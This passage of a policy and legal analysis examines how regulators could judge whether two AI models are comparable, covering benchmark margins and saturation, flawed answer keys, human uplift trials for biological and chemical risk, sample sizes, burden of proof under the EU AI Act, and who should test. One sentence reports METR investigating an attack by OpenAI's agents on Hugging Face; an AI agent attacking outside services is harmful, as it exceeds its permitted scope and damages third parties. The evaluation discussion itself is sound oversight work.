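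Neither definition refers to the margin, so a benchmark can meet both and still be useless for a particular clause. Suppose a reference model scores 98% and the margin is three points. No model can beat the reference by more than two points, so every new model would count as "no more capable", including one that never made a mistake. The reference model's score must therefore be below the maximum by clearly more than the margin.

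### Why one point can matter

A model that scores 98% fails twice as often as one that scores 99%, though people tend to dismiss the difference as trivial. This matters for work with many steps. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the better model has a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the other has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰). The better model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, about twice as many as the other.

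Mistakes matter less in real work when a model can notice them and try again, and test questions aren't the same as steps in a job. The calculation shows only that a small gap between scores near the maximum *can* correspond to a large gap in practice, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a small gap is harmless.

Only a large test can establish such a gap. On a 198-question test, a one-point lead is two questions. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, testers would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point lead. Testing the long job directly, or using harder questions that both models fail more often, usually works better.

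### Wrong answer keys

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately get on a benchmark. Auditors found serious flaws in 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, or 59.4% of those they audited. If nobody could solve these 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score in February 2026. A model that scored 90% would then be suspect, because it would have to pass at least 32 of the flawed problems.

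SWE-Bench Pro has a similar flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken. Software agents judged 27.4% broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best model scored 80.3%. If 30% of the problems are broken, even a model that solved every sound problem would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

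Lax tests, which accept incomplete fixes, could account for most of this. The engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. Faults in a benchmark can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. Two models might tie because one solves more of the sound problems while the other passes more of the lax tests with incomplete fixes.

When testers correct an answer key, they have to mark both models again, because comparing one model's old score with another's corrected score would be as misleading as giving them different questions. OpenAI found models useful for spotting faults, but in its review of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers judged more problems broken than the AI agents did. A regulator could use models to select suspicious questions and have experts decide what to do with them, without telling the experts which model would gain from each decision.

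### How long FrontierMath lasted

FrontierMath had nearly all of these issues in less than two years. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days. The main set has three tiers of difficulty, and an additional Tier 4 has 43 exceptionally hard problems.

When Epoch AI measured o3-mini at 11% in early 2025, the benchmark looked likely to last. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI more optimistic about progress than most forecasters, predicted the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

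Some of that rise was possible only because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If every flag was right and the errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Scores from before and after the correction therefore don't measure progress on the same test.

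In September, less than three months after Tier 4 was corrected, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

Tests of dangerous abilities can become too easy just as quickly. In the British and American government tests of Kimi K3, even the strongest models had succeeded on only about half of ExploitBench's tasks. Within weeks, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra. The test conditions may have differed, but once a model scores 100%, the benchmark can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

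### When a test is too hard

Harder questions can help separate models with equal scores, but they can also be so hard that nearly every model fails. On Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 unsolved conjectures, each model had to give a proof that a computer could check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none.

Those four aren't necessarily equal. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would still fail all 68 about 6% of the time, which would give it the same score as a model with no chance of solving any. This is a *floor effect*, in which a test is so hard that weak and moderately strong models look alike.

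The usual equivalence test fails when both models score zero or both score 100%. It estimates measurement error from the questions on which the models disagree. In these cases they never disagree, so the estimated error is zero and they count as equivalent under any margin, however narrow. A legal test should therefore exclude benchmarks on which either model is at the floor or the ceiling, and testers should set both limits before they see the scores.

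One remedy is to give partial credit, as the government testers did when they counted the steps Kimi K3 completed in a simulated attack. Testers can also include easier versions of the same tasks, so that a weak model solves some of them and a strong one doesn't solve them all.

Harder tests are also usually smaller, because experts have to write and mark them. Epoch AI argues that short, easily marked text questions no longer work, now that models have caught up with the experts who write them. It recommends tasks that are longer, include images or are difficult to mark, and accepts that these take more time and money.

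The fewer tasks a comparison uses, the wider its margin must be. If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, a one-sided comparison with 80% power needs a margin of about 13 points with 68 tasks, 17 with 43, and 35 with ten. A regulator who replaces a saturated benchmark of 500 questions with ten excellent research problems can detect a huge difference, like the one between Astra and the Kimi K3 system, but can't show that two models are within five points of each other. To show that, the regulator would have to pay for hundreds of new tasks and run both models on all of them before either could learn the answers.

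## Measure what people achieve with each model

Even a large, fresh benchmark measures only what a model does by itself. Rules about weapons and cyberattacks mostly address what a person could do with the model's help. Uplift studies measure how much that help improves people's results.

Two models can answer the same factual questions correctly but improve what users achieve by different amounts. One might explain a procedure clearly and detect the user's mistakes, while the other gives the right answer in jargon that is hard to follow. A higher test score can also make no practical difference if the user's main problem is a lack of manual skill.

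Uplift is also easier to connect with harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about novices doing laboratory work, in which forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, but a regulator could base a margin on it. No one can offer a similar estimate for a three-point difference on a biology quiz.

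Uplift is less relevant to the AI Act's "match or exceed" definition, which concerns capabilities. It is more relevant to the Code of Practice's "similarly safe or safer" comparison, because a trial with people could reveal an increase in risk that benchmarks miss.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether model B helps novices with a laboratory procedure any more than model A does. A sound trial would have these steps:

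1. Define the task, what counts as success and how long participants have.
2. Recruit people of a stated skill.
3. Assign them at random to A, B or neither, with the same training, pay and internet access for everyone. Fix the version of each model.
4. Keep the graders from knowing which group produced which work.
5. Fix the margin, and the rule for people who drop out, before anyone sees the results.
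6. Compare the difference between the two models' uplift with the margin.

For the second step, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights set both a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants in a trial of attack planning. Those in the chemistry group needed at least one college-level chemistry course but couldn't have finished a degree in the subject (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

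If 33% of people succeed with B, 30% with A and 12% without either, B's uplift is 21 percentage points and A's is 18. B's lead of three points is the same as the gap between 33% and 30%, because the 12% is subtracted from both and cancels out.

The trial still needs the group without a model, because some tasks can't separate a strong model from a weak one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one test on which people with AI models averaged 53% and people without them 58%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that contained the key method, which probably left the models little to add, so any two models might have tied on that test.

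Participants know whether they have an AI model, and this may affect how hard they try. But testers can hide *which* model a participant has by putting A and B behind the same chat window. Comparing two models directly is therefore less prone to this bias than comparing either with no model.

How a trial counts dropouts can decide whether its result is statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. When these 25 are counted as failures, 68.8% of the people with AI and 55.3% of those without it kept cells growing, a difference that misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.059). When they are excluded, the figures are 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference meets the threshold (p = 0.025).

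### Why separate trials compare models badly

It is tempting to take A's uplift from one trial and B's from another.

| Trial | Success without a model | Success with the model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 25% | 50% | 25 | 2.0 |

B has the larger gain in points, but A has the larger gain as a ratio. B's participants may have been more skilled, or their task easier, so these figures don't show how B would have done in A's trial. When both models are compared with the same control group, the model with the larger gain in points always has the larger ratio too.

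In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document a developer publishes about a new model), Anthropic reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but already published laboratory procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 people with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

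In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have helped more than its successor, Opus 4.6. But participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and the card warns that such differences may have affected the results.

METR's two trials with software developers are a harder case, because METR ran both with much the same method. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the later trial, which began in August 2025, ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more).

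Better tools may have turned a slowdown into a speed-up, but METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much had changed. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found.

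A reanalysis supports that suspicion. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they were most likely to hold back. A trial that gave everyone either A or B would mostly avoid this problem, since nobody would have to work without AI.

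### What the trials with novices found

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest in a real biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

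Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Lawyers on either side of a dispute could use this result. In percentage points, the 90% interval runs from about 8 points lower with AI to 5 points higher, so the two groups would pass an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. But the same data are also compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6. The planners had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and a ten-point margin would have made sense at those levels. When success rates are near zero, that margin would treat even large relative differences as equivalent, so here too a ratio or partial credit would work better.

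When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the statistical model after the trial, so this estimate is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it suggests a modest benefit.

On computer-based tasks, the benefit was much larger. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the trial wasn't fully random.

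Gupta and colleagues ran the biggest planning trial, in which 527 participants planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each type of weapon had three groups of about 45 people. One group had only the internet, and another had an unreleased model from the start. The third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

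An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The rule required strong evidence to establish uplift, so the other three results don't prove that uplift was absent. A provider couldn't use them to show that the model was harmless in biology. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from having a second day to think.

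None of these three trials compared one model with another. Hong's and Zhang's participants could switch freely among several models, and Amazon tested only its own. Anthropic has compared models more directly, but in much smaller trials. In one, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The institute found no human uplift trial at any of the other six developers it checked in July 2025.

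### When scores and people disagree

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on the laboratory trial by METR (2026). Novices who could use o3 and similar models that summer still showed no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

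People can also get less from a model than it can produce alone. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone. A model's own score is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what its users will achieve.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model scored 0.77 on one automated virology task, while the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Yet an outside panel that used Mythos 5 judged it more capable overall. Its lower score was partly due to its style, because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned credit under the marking scheme.

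Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 scored only two and three points apart on the two automated virology tasks, but people using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors. With 12 people in one group and 10 in the other, that difference in errors could easily be due to chance. Anthropic describes the improvement over the internet-only group as significant, but says only that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. Neither the close scores nor these small trials can establish whether the two models give people equal uplift.

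### How many people a comparison needs

People are a much more expensive sample than test questions. If each person either succeeds or fails, the number needed for each model is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

Here p is the success rate with either model and m is the margin, both written as fractions. The other two numbers come from a 5% error rate and 80% power, as for benchmark questions. If 30% succeed with either model and the margin is ten points, n is 0.42 × 8.57 ÷ 0.01, or about 360 people per model. The table shows the smallest margin that other group sizes can support.

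| People per model | Margin for an equivalence test (points) | Margin for a one-sided comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 57 | 49 |
| 45 | 28 | 24 |
| 77 | 22 | 18 |
| 360 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,440 | 5 | 4 |

Anthropic's protocol trial had about 11 people per model, Amazon's had about 45 in each group, and the laboratory trial had 77 people with AI. If these trials had compared two models' success rates using groups of these sizes, none could have ruled out a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points.

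With a control group of the same size, the full trial needs 1,080 people. Two separate trials would need more, because each control group adds its own sampling error. If 10% of people succeed without a model, each of the four groups would need about 510 people, or more than 2,000 in total.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and METR reports that it took four people more than a year. At that rate, a trial with 1,080 people would cost $13.4 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because METR says most of the costs were fixed. Comparing models requires a separate group of people for each one. METR says that adding another model is easy once participants have been recruited, but that applies when everyone can use all the models.

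A study needs fewer people if experts grade the work instead of only recording success or failure. If they mark each plan out of 100 and the marks have a standard deviation of 20, a study with a ten-mark margin needs only about 69 people per model. But a ten-mark difference isn't the same as a ten-percentage-point difference in success rate, and someone has to justify converting one into the other.

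A study also needs fewer participants if each one does one task with A and another with B, in random order. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a plan for a trial on repairing software flaws, calculates that 60 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect with this type of design. Ruling out a ten-point difference takes more people, but about 180 could replace the 720 in the two model groups if people's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The tasks would have to be equally hard, though, and what people learn from one model may help them when they use the other.

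*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter error rate of 0.5% for new causal claims. Using that rate for each side of the equivalence test would raise the required sample from 360 people per model to about 625.

### Objections and cheaper substitutes

Developers released four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks used between trials still predict what people can do with the models. This schedule works if a provider can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. A provider can't take back weights it has published, so the trial of an open model has to come before its release.

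The results also depend on who takes part. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped users more when they had more scientific expertise. The model that helps novices most might therefore not be the one that helps experts most, so a finding about undergraduates can't show whether a clause about trained biologists is met. Experts take longer to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

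It is also difficult to keep the groups apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that participants without AI may use it after hours, share information with others or encounter it in search results. In a comparison of A and B, someone assigned B could use A at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's devices and network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using it.

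The ethical limits are harder to overcome. Researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack, so they must have them either do real work on something harmless or write dangerous plans that nobody will carry out. Amazon's graders had to estimate whether a plan would work. A large trial makes the average of such estimates more precise, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should abandon statistical tests and instead describe how AI changes the way people work, partly because regulators don't currently need "some unambiguous single answer". A comparability clause does need a single answer, but detailed observation can still explain a result, for example by showing that participants failed because they ordered the wrong materials on a model's advice.

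Human trials work poorly when agents do most of the work. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report their hours because they did other things while an agent was running. An alternative is to test the agent alone. In Anthropic's protocol trial, five runs by Mythos Preview without a human averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people using it. If that similarity holds in larger tests, agent-only runs could replace human trials of written work at a small fraction of the cost. Testers would need many different tasks, since a hundred runs of one protocol are weak evidence about performance on any other.

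In tests of physical work, a skilled technician or a robot can carry out the model's instructions in place of a novice. OpenAI has tested models on improving a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, partly because the result is easy to measure. Scientific American describes an automated laboratory that ran experiments designed by GPT-5. Such tests directly compare the quality of two models' instructions but leave out the mistakes a novice would make, so they suit a clause about well-equipped users better than one about amateurs.

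Expert ratings are quicker still. For its September 2026 card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists work through dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 or lower. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With ratings that far apart, a panel of three can't support a narrow margin. Yet MCNAIR points out in an outside review that Anthropic's finding about novel weapons depends mostly on exercises with people. A fairer comparison would have the same experts rate both models without knowing which was which.

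### When a trial is worth the money

Anthropic says in its September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a sensible way to save money, but it depends on cheaper tests having already ranked the models correctly. A regulator could accept it for a model that is far behind on benchmarks, agent-only runs and expert ratings, but should be much more reluctant when those results conflict.

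A provider often has cheaper options than a trial. If it can't show that its new model is "similarly safe", it can do the full risk assessment or accept the stricter duties without proof that they are necessary. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

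The case for a full trial is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the cheaper tests leave the model's biological capabilities close to the margin, and the feared harm depends on how well novices can do hands-on work. A mistake there would be permanent. Even at $13 million, the trial would cost about as much as the €15 million fine in the AI Act, and far less than an outbreak. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, because an agent can attempt the whole task in a simulated network and testers can see whether it succeeded. A regulator would usually learn more from several hundred agent-only runs on varied targets than from a trial with several hundred volunteers.

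## Decide who tests and who must prove the point

A comparison can be inconclusive, so the law needs a default rule. Suppose model B scores two points higher than the reference model, A, on 200 questions. B alone is right on 20 of them and A alone on 16. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 3 points lower to 7 points higher, and the margin is five points.

The scores don't prove that the models are equivalent, because B could be more than five points ahead. They don't prove a difference either, because the interval includes zero. The outcome then depends on the clause and on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

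| Clause | If the regulator bears the burden | If the provider bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| B is exempt if it is no more capable than A | Exempt, because the regulator can't show a lead of over five points | Not exempt, because the provider can't show a lead of under five |
| B is covered if it is similar to A | Not covered, because the regulator can't show a gap of under five points | Covered, because the provider can't show a gap of over five |
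| B is covered if it matches or exceeds A | Covered, because B is at most three points behind | Covered, because the provider can't show that B is over five points behind |

Changing who bears the burden of proof reverses the result under the first two clauses, but not under "match or exceed", because even the lower end of the interval is within five points of A's score.

Both sides could have foreseen the problem. With 200 questions, a model exactly as capable as A would get the exemption about half the time, and only an exact tie would prove similarity. About 450 questions would give an equal model an 80% chance of exemption. If B really is two points better than A, its provider needs about 1,240 questions for the same chance.

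### How strong the proof must be

The law must also set a standard of proof. The tests above allow a 5% chance of error, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. If every size of gap was equally plausible before the test, these scores give an 84% chance that B's lead is under five points. A judge could therefore grant an exemption under the civil standard even though the evidence doesn't meet the 5% limit.

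The same scores imply a 75% chance that B is better than A, so the judge could also find that B is probably the more capable model. The 5% rate is easier to defend for an exemption from safety work, because the civil standard would in this case allow a 16% chance that B exceeds the margin. The rule should state the error rate so that the parties don't argue about it after seeing the scores.

### Who should bear the burden

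Under the EU AI Act, the burden of proof depends mainly on training compute. Suppose B scores two points lower than the weakest of the most advanced models, with an interval from 7 points lower to 3 points higher. If B took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it belongs in the top class, and it stays there because its provider can't prove that it falls short by more than five points. If B took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it stays out of the top class because the Commission can't prove that it comes within five points, unless the Commission has other grounds for designating it.

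Putting the burden of proof on the provider usually makes sense, because it has the model and can run more questions whenever the result is unclear. But a provider contesting the presumption has to compare its model with the most advanced ones, and most of those belong to rivals. The Commission could make this fairer by publishing the leading models' results on a fixed test.

Under the Code of Practice, a provider that wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" must allow for uncertainty with a wider safety margin. Model B could lead by seven points, so it shouldn't qualify. But the provider is the first to decide whether a model qualifies, so this burden has little effect unless the AI Office checks the decision.

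### Contesting a classification under Article 52

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the top class. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, and the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued on these duties set out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.
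2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. These should include actual or forecast benchmark results.
3. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.
4. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its reply and gives it access to the file.
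5. The Commission gives reasons for its decision. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and end only when the Commission tells it that the arguments have succeeded.

A provider often knows before training starts that its model will pass the threshold, so it may have to argue from forecasts of the model's capabilities. These forecasts can easily be wrong by more than the few points that separate B from the leading models.

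It is also unclear how strong the proof must be. Under Article 52, the provider has to "demonstrate" its claim, which suggests it must prove that the model falls short. The guidelines' wording could be easier to satisfy, since a party can call a presumption into question without disproving it. But "manifestly" implies that an inconclusive test isn't enough, so B's provider would probably lose on either reading. Safeguards don't help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

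The provider also has no official list of benchmarks to use. Mason Hayes & Curran, a law firm, reports that during the 2025 consultation the AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to identify general-purpose models reliably. The AI Office was discussing a different classification, but the Commission now expects providers to use the same kind of evidence to escape the top class. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note prioritised reviewing the compute threshold over the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold by April.

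A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and it needs new reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore challenge the "manifestly" standard in court. But EU courts traditionally look only for manifest errors on complex technical questions, so the provider would be more likely to succeed in disputing the legal standard than the scores.

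### Choosing the tester

| Tester | Access | Main incentive | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full for its own models, usually public for rivals' | To reduce its own duties | Lowest | Secrets stay inside, so outsiders can't check |
| Rival | Usually public only | To burden a competitor or justify its own choices | Moderate | Poor, since neither company wants to share secrets |
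| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer or the law allows | To keep its access and funding | High, and someone else must pay | Depends on contracts |
| Government institute | By agreement or legal order | To protect the public, under political pressure | High, paid by taxpayers | Legal duties of secrecy |

A company's evidence about a competitor's model is most useful as a reason to look more closely. A company that wants to drop a safeguard because a competitor has released a "comparable" model has an incentive to overrate that model, and it can't see what software runs behind the competitor's public service.

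Independent evaluators depend heavily on the companies they test. The Future of Life Institute collected details of their access in late 2025. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave before release was two to three weeks, less than the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests. Google DeepMind gave three to five weeks, and xAI more than five. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

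Companies also influenced what the public learned. OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included about outside tests, and Google DeepMind's own staff wrote the reports on its evaluators' work. Leaving out one unfavourable benchmark can change a comparison from a failure to a pass, so an evaluator working on a legal comparison should send its full results directly to the regulator.

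Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. This doesn't show that METR was biased, but few evaluators could have paid that much themselves. A regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator needs to please the company it tests.

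Lawmakers disagree about whether to require outside testing. Illinois requires it, while California and New York only make developers disclose whether they used it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Interest in requiring it is growing. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify independent verifiers by January 2028.

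Government institutes are the best choice for comparing two companies' models, because they can get similar access to both. In the United States, that access still depends on the companies' consent. CSIS reports that CAISI can test models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If the evaluation calls for it, the Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Commission's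 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

These powers may not cover every model the Commission wants to compare. *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office test a model to check that its provider is obeying the Act, if other information is insufficient. It also lets the Office investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the top class. A model below the compute threshold isn't yet in that class, so its provider could argue that the Commission has no right to demand the model's weights just to decide whether it belongs there. The Commission could still test the model through a public service, if there is one.

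The most practical arrangement is for developers to run the routine tests and for a government institute to repeat those with results close to the margin. The institute could hire independent evaluators for specialised subjects such as biology while keeping control of the questions and the results.

### Why most comparisons stay inside one company

The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter requires "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. This requirement prevents a real error, but in practice it mostly limits a provider to comparisons with its own models.

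Suppose a rival's public service secretly gives its model a search engine, which raises the model's score by four points. A new model that got the same score without a search engine would look no more capable than the rival's, even though it was four points better. The new model's provider couldn't discover this from the rival service's answers alone.

In principle, a provider could argue that it knows enough about a rival's model without having the parameters, but it would then need a wider safety margin to account for the missing information. If the rival's model came out after the Chapter's publication in July 2025, that model must also have passed a full risk assessment, which the rival has little reason to share. An older model with published weights is the most promising exception, but few new models would be weak enough to pass a comparison with it.

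Comparing two models from the same company has technical advantages, because the same engineers can run both with the same tools. But the company controls all the evidence. An established company can also use such comparisons to exempt its smaller models, which a new company with no earlier model can't do. The AI Office could reduce both problems by running its own comparison between a new model and a rival's, and telling the provider only the result.

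### Secret questions and the right to contest them

Private questions protect a test from contamination, but a provider can't challenge questions it has never seen. In the example of A and B, four faulty questions could change the result. If only B answered those four correctly, removing them would leave each model with 16 questions that only it answered correctly. The interval would shrink to 4.8 points in either direction, and B would qualify.

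The EU's rules for proceedings that may end in a fine offer a workable compromise. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. It receives edited versions of the documents cited in those findings, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. Those experts can't be the provider's employees or pass on what they read. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances.

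These detailed rules don't apply to classification disputes under Article 52, where the provider has only the general rights to a hearing and to its file. The Commission could still use the same method, but it would first have to resolve a problem with access to the test. The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. If a secret test written by the panel counts as an internal document, as it might, the provider's experts couldn't check the questions that decided the case.

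A fair procedure for secret questions could work as follows:

1. Before testing, the regulator publishes a digital fingerprint of the questions and answer key. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
2. The provider's outside experts review the questions without knowing which model answered them correctly, so they can't object only to the ones that hurt their client.
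3. A neutral expert rules on the objections, and the regulator scores both models again.
4. If the provider appeals, the regulator uses a second secret set of the same kind and difficulty.

The provider's engineers never see the questions. The procedure roughly doubles the cost of writing the test, but the regulator can use the reserve set for another case if nobody appeals.

### Fair notice, delegation and the courts

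In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts are more tolerant of vague rules for businesses when the penalties are only civil. Even so, a developer fined because its model was "comparable" to another could reasonably ask how it should have known how similar the two models had to be. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an unclear definition makes some companies do more than the law requires and others break it by accident.

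A legislature can define the required relation between the two models and the purpose of the comparison, and leave the benchmarks to an agency. It can require the agency to publish the tests and the margin before the duty applies. Agencies have more technical expertise than legislatures and can change their rules faster.

Federal agencies now need clearer permission from Congress to decide when two models have comparable capabilities. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now follow an agency's interpretation only if it persuades them or if Congress gave the agency the power to decide.

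*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy defined them as motors with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011, a court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today, the court would probably choose the better definition itself.

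An agency that interpreted "comparable" as "within five points" would be in a worse position, because nothing in the word favours five points over four. Congress should therefore expressly authorise the agency to choose the benchmarks, margin and error rate. If Congress authorised the agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency might be unable to switch to testing capabilities later.

Giving an agency very broad permission also carries legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political significance, and choosing which AI models to regulate could be one. The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, is a smaller obstacle for now. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down laws only twice, both in 1935.

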